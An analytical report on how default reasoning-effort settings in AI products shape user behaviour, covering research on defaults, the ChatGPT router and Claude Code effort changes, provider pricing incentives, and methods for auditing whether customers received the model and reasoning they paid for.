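| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Structure came out best after the correction, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.00 to 0.43 with all results and from 0.00 to 0.49 with the most precise ones. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this category undecided. The category also includes nudges that are not defaults, so the figures do not show conclusively how well defaults work on their own.

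Some nudges can work even when the average effect is near zero. If half of a set of nudges raised take-up by ten points and half lowered it by ten, the average would be zero even though every nudge changed take-up. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) shows that the model used by Maier and colleagues implies a wide spread of effects, with the positive ones averaging 0.26. This is a fair objection to the title of Maier and colleagues' paper, but it doesn't help a designer predict whether a particular nudge will work.

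Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found corrected averages close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.08. They name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they base this on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

Trials that government teams ran avoid much of the publication problem, because the teams recorded every result. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference.

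The 1.4-point figure does not measure the effect of defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the only government trial that changed one. Most of the nudges they included were reworded letters and emails. They note that institutional constraints largely prevented the government teams from changing defaults, which tend to have larger effects.

The case that defaults shape choices therefore rests mainly on other evidence. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias, the results suggested that studies with large effects were missing, rather than studies with small ones, though they caution that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. The pension studies are more reassuring because they follow everyone a company hired in a given period and find a very large effect. We can safely conclude that defaults often change choices, but the 27-point average is a poor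 forecast of the effect in any new setting.

### Pension effects over the long run

A default's large initial effect can shrink over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using a method like that of the early studies, they estimated an average effect on saving of 2.6% of income, but this fell to 0.6% once they counted what happened later.

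Part of the reason is that people who had to opt in caught up. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. Choi and colleagues found that employees not subject to automatic enrolment also raised their contribution rates faster than those who were.

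Many people also rejected the yearly increases. Across 21 companies, only 43% of employees accepted the default increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Earlier research put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly recorded who opted out before the first increase was due. Acceptance was around 60% in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees in their sample may have been more aware of the date of each increase.

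The remaining causes are specific to pensions. Employees often left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

### Search engines

The closest parallel to an AI model's settings is probably the default search engine. People use it many times a day, see the results at once and can change it in a minute or two. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months. The table shows what happened to people who started with Google.

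| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Trial, then active choice | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked which they wanted | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | About 40% |

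Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, since only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group chose to switch. But of those who had accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it when the researchers asked them the same question. The main difference between the groups was that one had used Bing. In a later survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% that they had got used to it.

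The default-change group's results reflect inattention as well as learning. Among people who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. The table exaggerates the difference between the last two groups, because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among those who accepted, Bing's share after two months was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the group that made an active choice after its trial.

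Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose. In the model, the effort of switching explains almost none of the default's effect, but 34% of users are permanently inattentive and would keep the default even if they strongly preferred the alternative.

Poorer results drove away surprisingly few people. For some people who had agreed to try Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the links on each page. They clicked the top link less often and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The true drop could have been as large as nine points.

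Choice screens, which make people pick a browser or search engine when they set up a device, have also had small effects. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, which found that the screen Google introduced on Android devices in the European Union had little effect on market shares. Their own model predicts that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Asking people to choose has more effect when they dislike the default. Among the few participants who started with Bing, 14% switched to Google when asked.

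In the model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave users an average of $73 a year worse off, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less. If browsers instead started with Bing and showed a choice screen only after people had used it for a while, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

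These figures come from a study completed by 1,461 paid survey takers on desktop computers, who were younger and better educated than the average American. Inattention may be more common among people who don't sign up for research.

### What should carry over to a reasoning setting

A user can change an AI model's effort level before every message and see the answer within seconds or minutes. A new employee makes a pension choice once and may not feel the result for decades, and an organ donor never sees it. The size of the default effects found for pensions and organ donation should therefore not carry over to effort levels. Some of the long-run shrinkage in the pension effect comes from job changes and cash withdrawals, and that part should not carry over either. But regular users have many chances to find a setting that suits them, so the default's effect on them should fade, as the pension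 default's effect did when employees who were not automatically enrolled caught up.

The influence of defaults probably won't disappear. Participants in the search experiment searched about 11 times a day, and many still kept a default they had meant to change. Using a setting often and being able to change it easily are therefore not enough to make people think about it.

The effort of switching may also matter more than it did for search engines, because a user who sets the level for each message repeats that effort every time for a small gain. In the earlier example, a slow answer is 20 percentage points more likely to be right and costs an extra 31.5 cents in waiting and computing. If a right answer is worth $2, the slow answer leaves the user 8.5 cents better off. But if the user needs 20 seconds to notice that the question is hard and change the setting, that time costs 10 cents at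 30 cents a minute, so the user is better off keeping the default. The effort is trivial for the man with the ibuprofen, who would gain $9.69, so he would keep a fast default only if he trusted it or didn't think about the setting.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and little or none when they had longer. A default effort level should therefore have more influence on someone typing a quick question, who is unlikely to weigh up the options first, than on someone preparing a long research task, who has more reason to stop and choose.

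Users will probably also treat the default as a recommendation, since the provider knows far more than they do about how its models perform at each level. A label such as "recommended" would presumably add to the effect. Explaining the default might not reduce it much. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that people respond to a nudge whether or not they are told about it, but that their response does depend on whether they already wanted the option. A default is therefore most likely to influence users who have no view about reasoning.

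Seeing results quickly helps users correct some defaults more than others. People notice a needless wait more easily than a wrong answer, so a default of fast answers should last longer than an equally unsuitable default of slow ones, at least outside work such as programming. The experiment with reversed search results suggests that people may not switch even when they notice a drop in quality.

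Trying a higher effort level helps users less than trying a different search engine does. People who used Bing for two weeks could judge whether its results were useful, but users often can't judge what extra reasoning added. After two weeks at a higher effort level, a programmer could conclude that the wait is worth it, while someone with medical questions could wrongly conclude that it is a waste of time.

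The organ donation figures also suggest caution in measuring the effect of a new default. If a provider raises the default effort level, the number of requests answered with reasoning will rise immediately, much as the consent rate does under a presumed-consent law. The gain in right answers depends on which requests are moved. Moving 1,000 requests to the slow model adds 200 right answers if accuracy on them rises by 20 points, as in the example, and almost none if the fast model would have answered them correctly anyway.

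## What happened when ChatGPT and Claude Code changed their defaults

OpenAI and Anthropic each changed how much reasoning users get by default, then undid at least part of the change. OpenAI made automatic routing the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, then withdrew it from free users that December and from Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, in March 2026 and restored it five weeks later.

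These are natural experiments, changes that a company made for its own reasons but that can still show how people respond. Their main weakness is the lack of a control group. If more people use reasoning after a company changes a default, the cause may be the default, or it may be a new model or a higher usage limit that arrived the same week. Comparing them with a group that did not get the change helps, because anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

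### ChatGPT makes routing the default

The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 launches with automatic routing for free and paying users |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| 17 September 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business users get a thinking-time control, and the default for Plus falls |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic routing ends for Free and Go users |
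| 10 January to 4 February 2026 | OpenAI shortens thinking time at three levels, then restores one of them |
| 17 March 2026 | Auto moves from the main list of options into a Configure menu |
| 10 June 2026 | The picker for Plus and Pro offers Instant, Medium and High, with more levels on Pro |
| 6 to 14 August 2026 | Plus and Pro get an effort slider, and Free and Go get a Think button |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro users |

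Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model in ChatGPT generally had to pick one from a menu. Three days after the launch, Altman published figures, which Willison (2025) reproduced, showing that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

Willison rightly commented that the figures showed how few people had used the old menu to get a better model, but they don't show that everyone else preferred fast answers. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model*, until a redesign in 2026 the options were still in a menu that few people knew about.

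The router is probably the main reason for the rise among free users, since little else could multiply their use of reasoning by seven in a few days, though curiosity about a new model may have contributed. The figure for Plus subscribers is harder to interpret because OpenAI was raising their reasoning limits around the same time, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* reports. The full effect of routing may have been larger than these early figures suggest, because GPT-5 had not yet reached everyone and the router had failed for part of the first day.

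The figures also count people rather than messages, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Suppose the router sent a random 2% of everyone's messages to the reasoning model. Someone who wrote four messages in a day would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one answer from it (1 − 0.98⁴), and someone who wrote 14 would have about a 25% chance. Heavier use alone could therefore explain the gap between free users and Plus subscribers, even if both groups wanted the same thing and the router treated them alike.

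Two days after Altman's post, OpenAI added a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes him as saying that "most users will want Auto." Paying users kept some form of automatic switching for 13 months, and free users kept it for four.

### Free users lose the router

On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI ended automatic routing for Free and Go users. The fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, became their default, and they had to select the deliberative model, Thinking, from a tools menu. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice."

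Taken literally, this is a weak reason. Free users could already select Thinking themselves, so the change only removed an option. A switch to turn routing on or off, which OpenAI later gave paying users, would have given free users more choice. The best defence of OpenAI's wording is that people would no longer get a slow answer they hadn't asked for.

WIRED, which first reported the change, cited an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Slow answers may well have put people off, but daily use could also have fallen because GPT-5 replaced a model that many users were attached to, or because users found GPT-5 too reserved. OpenAI made its personality warmer on 15 August after complaints. To isolate the router's effect, OpenAI would have had to give it to a random subset of users and compare them with the rest.

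The third explanation is cost. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not checking which model they had. Gizmodo is guessing at the motive, but the change must have made free users cheaper to serve unless a great many of them started selecting Thinking.

All three explanations could be true at once. If slow answers were driving people away, daily use after December should have been higher than it would otherwise have been. A company interested only in cost would have kept the new default either way.

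Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic routing in December, so they could serve as a rough control group. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect of removal = (free users after − free users before) − (subscribers after − subscribers before)

Suppose the share using reasoning each day fell from 7% to 2% among free users and rose from 24% to 27% among subscribers, who also got GPT-5.2 that day. The estimated effect would be −5 − 3, or −8 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have risen by three points without the removal. That is doubtful, because when GPT-5 launched, the share rose by at least six points in one group and 17 in the other.

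Altman's figures give a rough idea of how many people the change affected. If 7% of free users were still getting some reasoning each day in December, and manual use went back to its old level of under 1%, more than six in seven of them would have lost it. This may overstate the loss, because GPT-5.2 Instant may have reasoned lightly about harder questions, as OpenAI said in November that the previous fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did.

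The Decoder criticised the December change, arguing that people have learned to expect faster products to be better and that OpenAI should have taught them that slower AI answers are often better. Teaching users might help, but Anthropic later found that explaining a reasoning setting did not lead most people to change it.

### Shorter thinking under the same labels

OpenAI also reduced reasoning for people who had asked the model to reason. After some users complained that GPT-5 Thinking took too long, OpenAI introduced the thinking-time setting in September 2025 and presented it as giving users more control. But it also made Standard the default for Plus subscribers, who had previously been on the longer Extended level. Subscribers who wanted the old amount of reasoning had to switch back once, and ChatGPT then remembered their choice.

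OpenAI next cut thinking time while keeping the same level names. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened thinking time at the Standard and Light levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened thinking time at the Extended level by mistake. On 3 February it made another small cut to Standard, and the next day it restored Extended's earlier thinking time. OpenAI did not publish the size of any of these cuts.

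For 25 days, a subscriber who overrode the default and selected Extended to check a tenancy agreement got less reasoning than the same setting had given in December, although the control was still labelled Extended.

The accidental cut would have made an unusually good natural experiment. OpenAI hadn't announced it, so users couldn't have been reacting to the news, and OpenAI later reversed it. A researcher who had sent the same hard questions to Extended every week from December to February could have measured how accuracy fell and recovered. The Heavy level, which OpenAI didn't list among those it changed, could have served as a control.

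OpenAI bases these adjustments on "ongoing experiments" to balance quality and speed, so it probably has better evidence than any outsider does. Its conclusion that users preferred faster responses depends on how it measured preference, since ratings and return visits don't reflect wrong answers that users believe.

### From a router to a slider

OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from paying users in stages. In March 2026 it reduced the main options to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved automatic switching into the Configure menu. The setting stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto. In April OpenAI moved the web model picker to the message box, and in June it let subscribers using the phone apps hold down the send button to choose a model for one message without changing the default.

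The June picker dropped the Light level and renamed Standard to Medium, Extended to High and Heavy to Extra High. Users could still decide whether Instant switched to Medium when a question seemed to need it, but they had to find the option in the settings.

In August, OpenAI replaced the list with a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers. In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, The Decoder doubts that more controls help, because people had largely ignored the old model switcher and picking the right model probably mattered more than choosing among five levels of reasoning. The old switcher was much harder to find, which weakens the first objection. OpenAI has the records for a fair test, which would compare how often people changed the level before and after the control moved to the message box.

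Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and a Think button for harder questions. The button makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a stronger model, so The Decoder concluded that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default, and reported about 62% fewer responses with a factual error on questions about finance, medicine and law.

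Both points are correct, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because an improvement in the model can hide errors that the default causes. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant made an error in 20% of such answers. A 62% reduction would bring that to 7.6%, so free users would get better answers than before, even if stronger reasoning would have prevented half of the remaining errors.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers and removed the Higher intelligence setting that controlled it on the web, without giving a reason. Few people may have been using the feature by then, but that would not show that they disliked it, because OpenAI had been making it less visible for six months.

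ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons, and Business accounts kept automatic reasoning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, the only Enterprise and Edu workspaces that kept it are those set up for specialised medical routing. Medicine is one of the fields where a wrong answer can do the most harm, but a free user with a medical question has to know to press Think.

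OpenAI's pages differ on which model free users now get. The release notes for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, while the help page on models, updated in late November, lists GPT-5.6 Luna for both ordinary answers and Think. The rollout may have stalled, or the help page may be partly out of date. OpenAI reportedly plans to retire GPT-5.6 as it introduces GPT-6.2, so the difference may not last long (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

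Blake also describes users mourning GPT-5.6 and calling its replacement inferior. Like the complaints at the launch of GPT-5, these are poor evidence about the reasoning default that came with the new model.

Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while still reasoning and add to the answer later. Users can start reading sooner, which might make reasoning by default more acceptable. OpenAI has not restored automatic switching for Plus and Pro, so nobody has yet tested whether users who disliked the router would accept one with a shorter wait.

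### Claude Code lowers its default effort

Claude Code went the other way. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the tool defaulted to high effort when Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. Some users then complained that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The long reasoning also used up their allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it avoided occasional very long waits.

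On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default effort level for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and explained why in a message inside the tool. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. To make the setting easier to see and change, Anthropic first added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more reasoning. Most users still kept medium.

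Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April, calling the March change "the wrong tradeoff." Users had told the company that they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. When Opus 4.7 came out later that month, Anthropic set the model's default one level higher, at extra high.

Two unrelated faults make it harder to tell how much of the dissatisfaction was due to the lower effort. The first affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. To save money, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier changes, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably made users reach their limits sooner.

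The second fault was an instruction meant to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in its first tests, but on one test in a broader set, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored 3% lower. The table shows how the three changes overlapped in 2026.

| Period | Default effort | Other fault |
|---|---|---|
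| Before 4 March | High | None |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Lost reasoning after a break |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Lost reasoning after a break |
| 10 to 15 April | High | None |
| 16 to 19 April | High, or extra high for Opus 4.7 | Limits on length |
| From 20 April | High, or extra high for Opus 4.7 | None |

The clearest evidence about the lower default comes from the first 22 days, before either fault appeared. Users were already complaining then, which supports Anthropic's view that the lower effort was a cause. But Anthropic had trouble telling those early reports from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. A complaint from early April could have been about medium effort, the lost reasoning or both. Anthropic restored high effort and fixed the bug three days apart,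 so it is also hard to say which change helped more.

Developers who used the same models directly were a possible control group for Anthropic, because none of the three changes affected them. They differ from Claude Code users in many ways, and they set the effort level themselves. Still, if their opinion of Opus 4.6 had also fallen in March, the new default in Claude Code could not have been the reason.

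The episode is more useful as evidence of how people respond to a default than of how medium effort affects code quality, which a tester can measure by running the same tasks at both levels. Oddly, users complained enough to make Anthropic reverse the change, yet most of them never adjusted the setting that would have solved the problem.

One explanation is that most users were content with medium and a dissatisfied minority complained. Another is that many people ignored the notices or assumed that Anthropic had chosen the best level for them. The search engine experiment found that about a third of people would keep a default even if they strongly preferred the alternative. The number of Claude Code users who kept medium therefore doesn't show whether it was right for them. The same applies to high effort, if most users have kept it since April.

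Relying on complaints has a different problem, which is that users complain about whichever default they have. When the default was high effort, Anthropic heard from users who were tired of waiting, and when it was medium, it heard from users who wanted better code. Satisfied users had little reason to write in either case. A company that only reacts to complaints could keep moving the default back and forth.

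Anthropic has said it will gradually roll out any future change that might reduce intelligence, with a longer trial period and a wider set of tests. A gradual rollout would give Anthropic a proper control group if it chose at random who got the change first. It could then compare, for example, how often users in each group had to ask Claude to fix code that Claude had written.

### Casual and professional users

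Many casual ChatGPT users seem to have accepted faster answers, while professional users of Claude Code asked for more reasoning by default. Few free ChatGPT users picked reasoning models before the router, and the router reportedly hurt daily use. The evidence for Claude Code is feedback from an unknown share of users. Neither company has published a representative survey of what users want.

The contrast is plausible because a right answer is worth different amounts to the two groups. At the average American wage, the slow answer in the earlier example is worth the wait once a right answer is worth about $2.81. A right answer that saves a programmer ten minutes of looking for a bug is worth about $5.60 at that wage, so the slow answer is the better choice. Someone settling an argument about which year a film came out might value the right answer at 20 cents, so the fast answer makes more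 sense.

Programmers are also more likely to discover that a fast answer was wrong, and a longer wait may inconvenience them little because they can often do something else while an agent works. The complaints may therefore depend as much on which errors people can see as on how much accuracy they want.

Another explanation is that the companies acted on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI reportedly acted on how many people came back each day, a number that falls quickly when waiting irritates them. Anthropic acted on what users said about the quality of their work. If OpenAI had relied on written complaints from its most demanding free users, it might have kept the router, and if Anthropic had relied on how many people kept the default, it might have stayed at medium.

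The groups also overlap. Some free ChatGPT users write software or ask about their health, and some Claude Code users build small programs for fun, so a default based on the typical member of each group will suit some people badly.

Professional users do not necessarily want high effort on every model. Opus 5.5, which is much newer than the models in the March dispute, defaults to medium effort. A better model may do at medium what an older one could do only at high, and OpenAI warns that thinking times are not directly comparable across models. Claude Code users objected to a drop in quality on models they already knew.

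## The provider's interest in how much reasoning is used

After the changes to ChatGPT and Claude Code, critics suspected each company of trying to save money. Whether a provider gains or loses from extra reasoning depends on how it charges for that reasoning.

### How the price changes the incentive

Sun and colleagues took software repair tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level and calculated their average cost at OpenAI's published prices. It was $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra high, so the extra 97 cents bought no additional solutions. Suppose a customer runs 200 such tasks a month and the provider's computing costs half the published price. The table shows what the provider has left after paying for the computing.

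| How the customer pays | Low effort | Extra high effort |
|---|---|---|
| By the token | $27 | $124 |
| $200 monthly subscription | $173 | $76 |
| Free | −$27 | −$124 |

The same extra reasoning earns the provider $97 from the first customer and costs it $97 for each of the others. OpenAI gives free users unlimited everyday text chats, so its main way to limit the cost of serving them is to make each answer cheaper.

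Fear of losing customers is a weaker check on the provider than it may seem. If the provider in this example moved its subscribers from extra high to low effort, it would make a larger profit unless more than 56% of them left (1 − 76/173). If subscribers have a usage allowance measured in computing, those who always use all of it cost the provider the same at any effort level, and more reasoning only gives them fewer answers. Reducing reasoning then saves the provider money only on subscribers who stay below the limit. The provider may gain from longer reasoning if those who reach the limit buy more usage.

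When users pay by the token, competition does not necessarily prevent waste. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider charges 25% above cost and can produce an answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or one with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. A user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents is 54 cents better off with the cheaper answer. But the only competitor is so much worse that the user will stay either way, so the provider chooses the expensive answer and earns 25 cents instead of about 6. In the paper's experiments with open models, such a market was up to 19% inefficient. The analysis has the provider set the amount of reasoning, so the problem should be smaller where developers choose the effort level themselves.

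A provider can also use the default. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a user who can keep the default amount of reasoning, change it or leave. As long as the service is worth using at all, the user keeps the default if

value of the default + δ ≥ value of the user's best setting

where δ is what the user gains by not having to change anything. If δ is zero, the default has no influence. In the earlier example, changing the setting took 20 seconds, worth 10 cents, so a provider could choose a default that left the user up to 10 cents worse off per request. The model assumes that users know exactly what extra reasoning is worth to them. Since they usually don't, the provider probably has more room than this.

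### Why users cannot easily check

Providers usually show at most a summary of the reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) reports that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by more than ten to one, so a customer may pay mostly for text they cannot read.

The answers are also weak evidence of how much reasoning was used, because even a good setting produces some wrong ones. Suppose a user pays for slow answers that are right 90% of the time but secretly gets fast ones that are right 70% of the time. In ten questions, the user should expect three wrong answers instead of one. But genuine slow answers would also include two or more errors in about 26% of sets of ten, and three or more in 7%. A user who got three wrong answers might not notice them all, and could reasonably attribute them to chance if they did.

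### Fallbacks at usage limits

Some switches to a weaker setting are documented. When subscribers to the $200 ChatGPT plan reach their weekly GPT-6 Pro limit, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. They may still have an unused allowance for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, a stronger option, but they have to select it themselves. The automatic choice probably costs OpenAI less.

When a subscriber reaches a limit on Medium, High or Extra High, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", according to OpenAI's help page, which doesn't name the model. ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets, if that information is available.

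Subscribers can't always tell which model answered them by comparing models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free users, can't be selected by name in standard ChatGPT conversations, though developers can use it directly. A subscriber who suspects that Luna answered after they reached a usage limit therefore can't ask it the same question there and compare the answers.

### Testing which model answered

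Most research on checking providers concerns companies that host or resell other companies' models. The obvious way for them to cheat is to advertise one model and run a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an unofficial reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

Subtler substitutions are much harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could detect quantization, which saves money by storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version did no better than guessing. Exam scores helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on larger models, but became useless when the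 provider substituted the quantized model for only 20% of requests.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports better results for detecting when a provider substitutes a different model. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers would be from that model. After adjusting for settings that affect all the answers, the tester counts the outliers. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, the method wrongly flagged services running the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. It never detected the substitution in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

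### Testing how much reasoning a customer received

A provider can also run the model a customer paid for, but at a lower effort level. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) developed a test for this in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* and used it on relays, companies that forward customers' requests to model providers. The tester sends the same problem twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer paid for and once at low effort or with reasoning off. If the relay has reduced the paid request to the lower level, the two answers are equally likely to be the better one. If the answer to the paid request is consistently better, the relay must be treating the two requests differently.

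The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit and each time stakes a fraction f of the current amount on the paid answer. After s wins and l losses, the tester has

(1 + f)^s · (1 − f)^l

Ties leave this amount unchanged. The tester averages it over every f from 0 to 1 and certifies the relay if the average reaches 20. A relay that treats both requests the same has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Seven wins in a row are enough, because they bring the average to about 32.

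In a controlled trial, the test certified every honest service, but also 3.7% of those that had lowered the reasoning effort. It also detected relays that added a delay to hide the change. With Gemini 3 Flash, paid requests took 31.6 seconds on a relay that added a delay and 34.1 seconds on an honest one, so a long wait does not prove that the model reasoned for longer.

Zhang and colleagues ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays, and six relays failed at least one. In nine of the 20 failures, the relay appeared to have lowered the effort the customer had paid for, and in the other 11 it appeared to have raised the effort on low-effort requests. One relay that appeared to raise it charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another relay did. Relays that charge a flat fee gain from lowering effort and those that charge by the token gain from raising it, but the study does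 not match the failures to each relay's pricing. It also does not implicate the model makers, since the relays stood between them and the customer.

The test was too expensive to use on some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same result at both effort levels in 29 of 30 pairs, and an audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. Customers of these models would therefore lose little if the provider secretly reduced reasoning on problems that a program can score. They might lose more on writing or analysis, where the test can't yet be used because it needs an objective way to score answers.

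### Checking the token count

A provider paid by the token could also report more tokens than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider might report four. In tests on a small Llama model, a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% while reporting only plausible splits, though this fell to 0.28% under the strictest sampling setting. The paper recommends charging by the character, which would remove any gain from splitting words differently, but not the gain from making a model write more.

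Hidden reasoning is harder to count because the customer never sees the text. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider gives an outside auditor fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and the auditor checks how many there are and whether their content is relevant to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the length from the question and answer. But in *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can pass both kinds of check because it controls the evidence.

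Even an accurate token count can include padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 live services for signs that the provider was secretly lengthening visible answers, and flagged seven. In earlier tests on open models, the audit wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest cases. However, a flag can also result from an undisclosed change meant to make answers more thorough, so the seven flags do not prove that the providers intended to overcharge.

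### Reasons other than profit

Computing capacity is limited, so long reasoning for one user can leave less for others. PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits* calls usage limits a challenge across the industry as computing costs rise. A provider whose system reasoned at length about every trivial question would have to lower those limits, raise its prices or make people wait.

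Users also lose time waiting for an answer, and that time made up most of the slow answer's extra cost in the earlier example. A provider that cared only about its users would therefore still give many of them fast answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they adjusted the amount of reasoning partly in response to complaints or tests of what users preferred.

Some of the providers' decisions are also hard to explain as cost-cutting. OpenAI's router gave many more free users access to reasoning in August 2025, and Anthropic restored high effort in Claude Code in April 2026. Either company may have accepted higher costs to attract or keep customers, which would still serve its long-term interest.

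Some users suspected Anthropic of lowering the default effort to save money or to free computing capacity for its Mythos model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that computing constraints or Mythos was the reason. Anthropic later wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." That can be true even if users' answers did get worse, because a lower default effort weakens typical answers without changing the model.

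### Telling cost-saving from service

A provider may reduce reasoning to save money or because its users dislike waiting, so the reduction alone does not show which motive it has. Comparing customers who pay in different ways would help. If people doing similar work dislike waiting equally, a provider responding to that dislike should shorten reasoning for both subscribers and customers who pay by the token, while a provider protecting its margin would shorten it only for subscribers. OpenAI removed the router from free accounts in December 2025, which fits a cost motive, but free users may also have needed reasoning less.

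An outsider could also test whether reasoning varies with the time of day by sending the same hard questions every hour for several weeks and recording the accuracy and, where available, the number of reasoning tokens. If both fell whenever demand was high, scarce computing would be a better explanation than user preference, since people do not value correct answers less at busy times. This would show that the provider was rationing, though the rationing might be justified.

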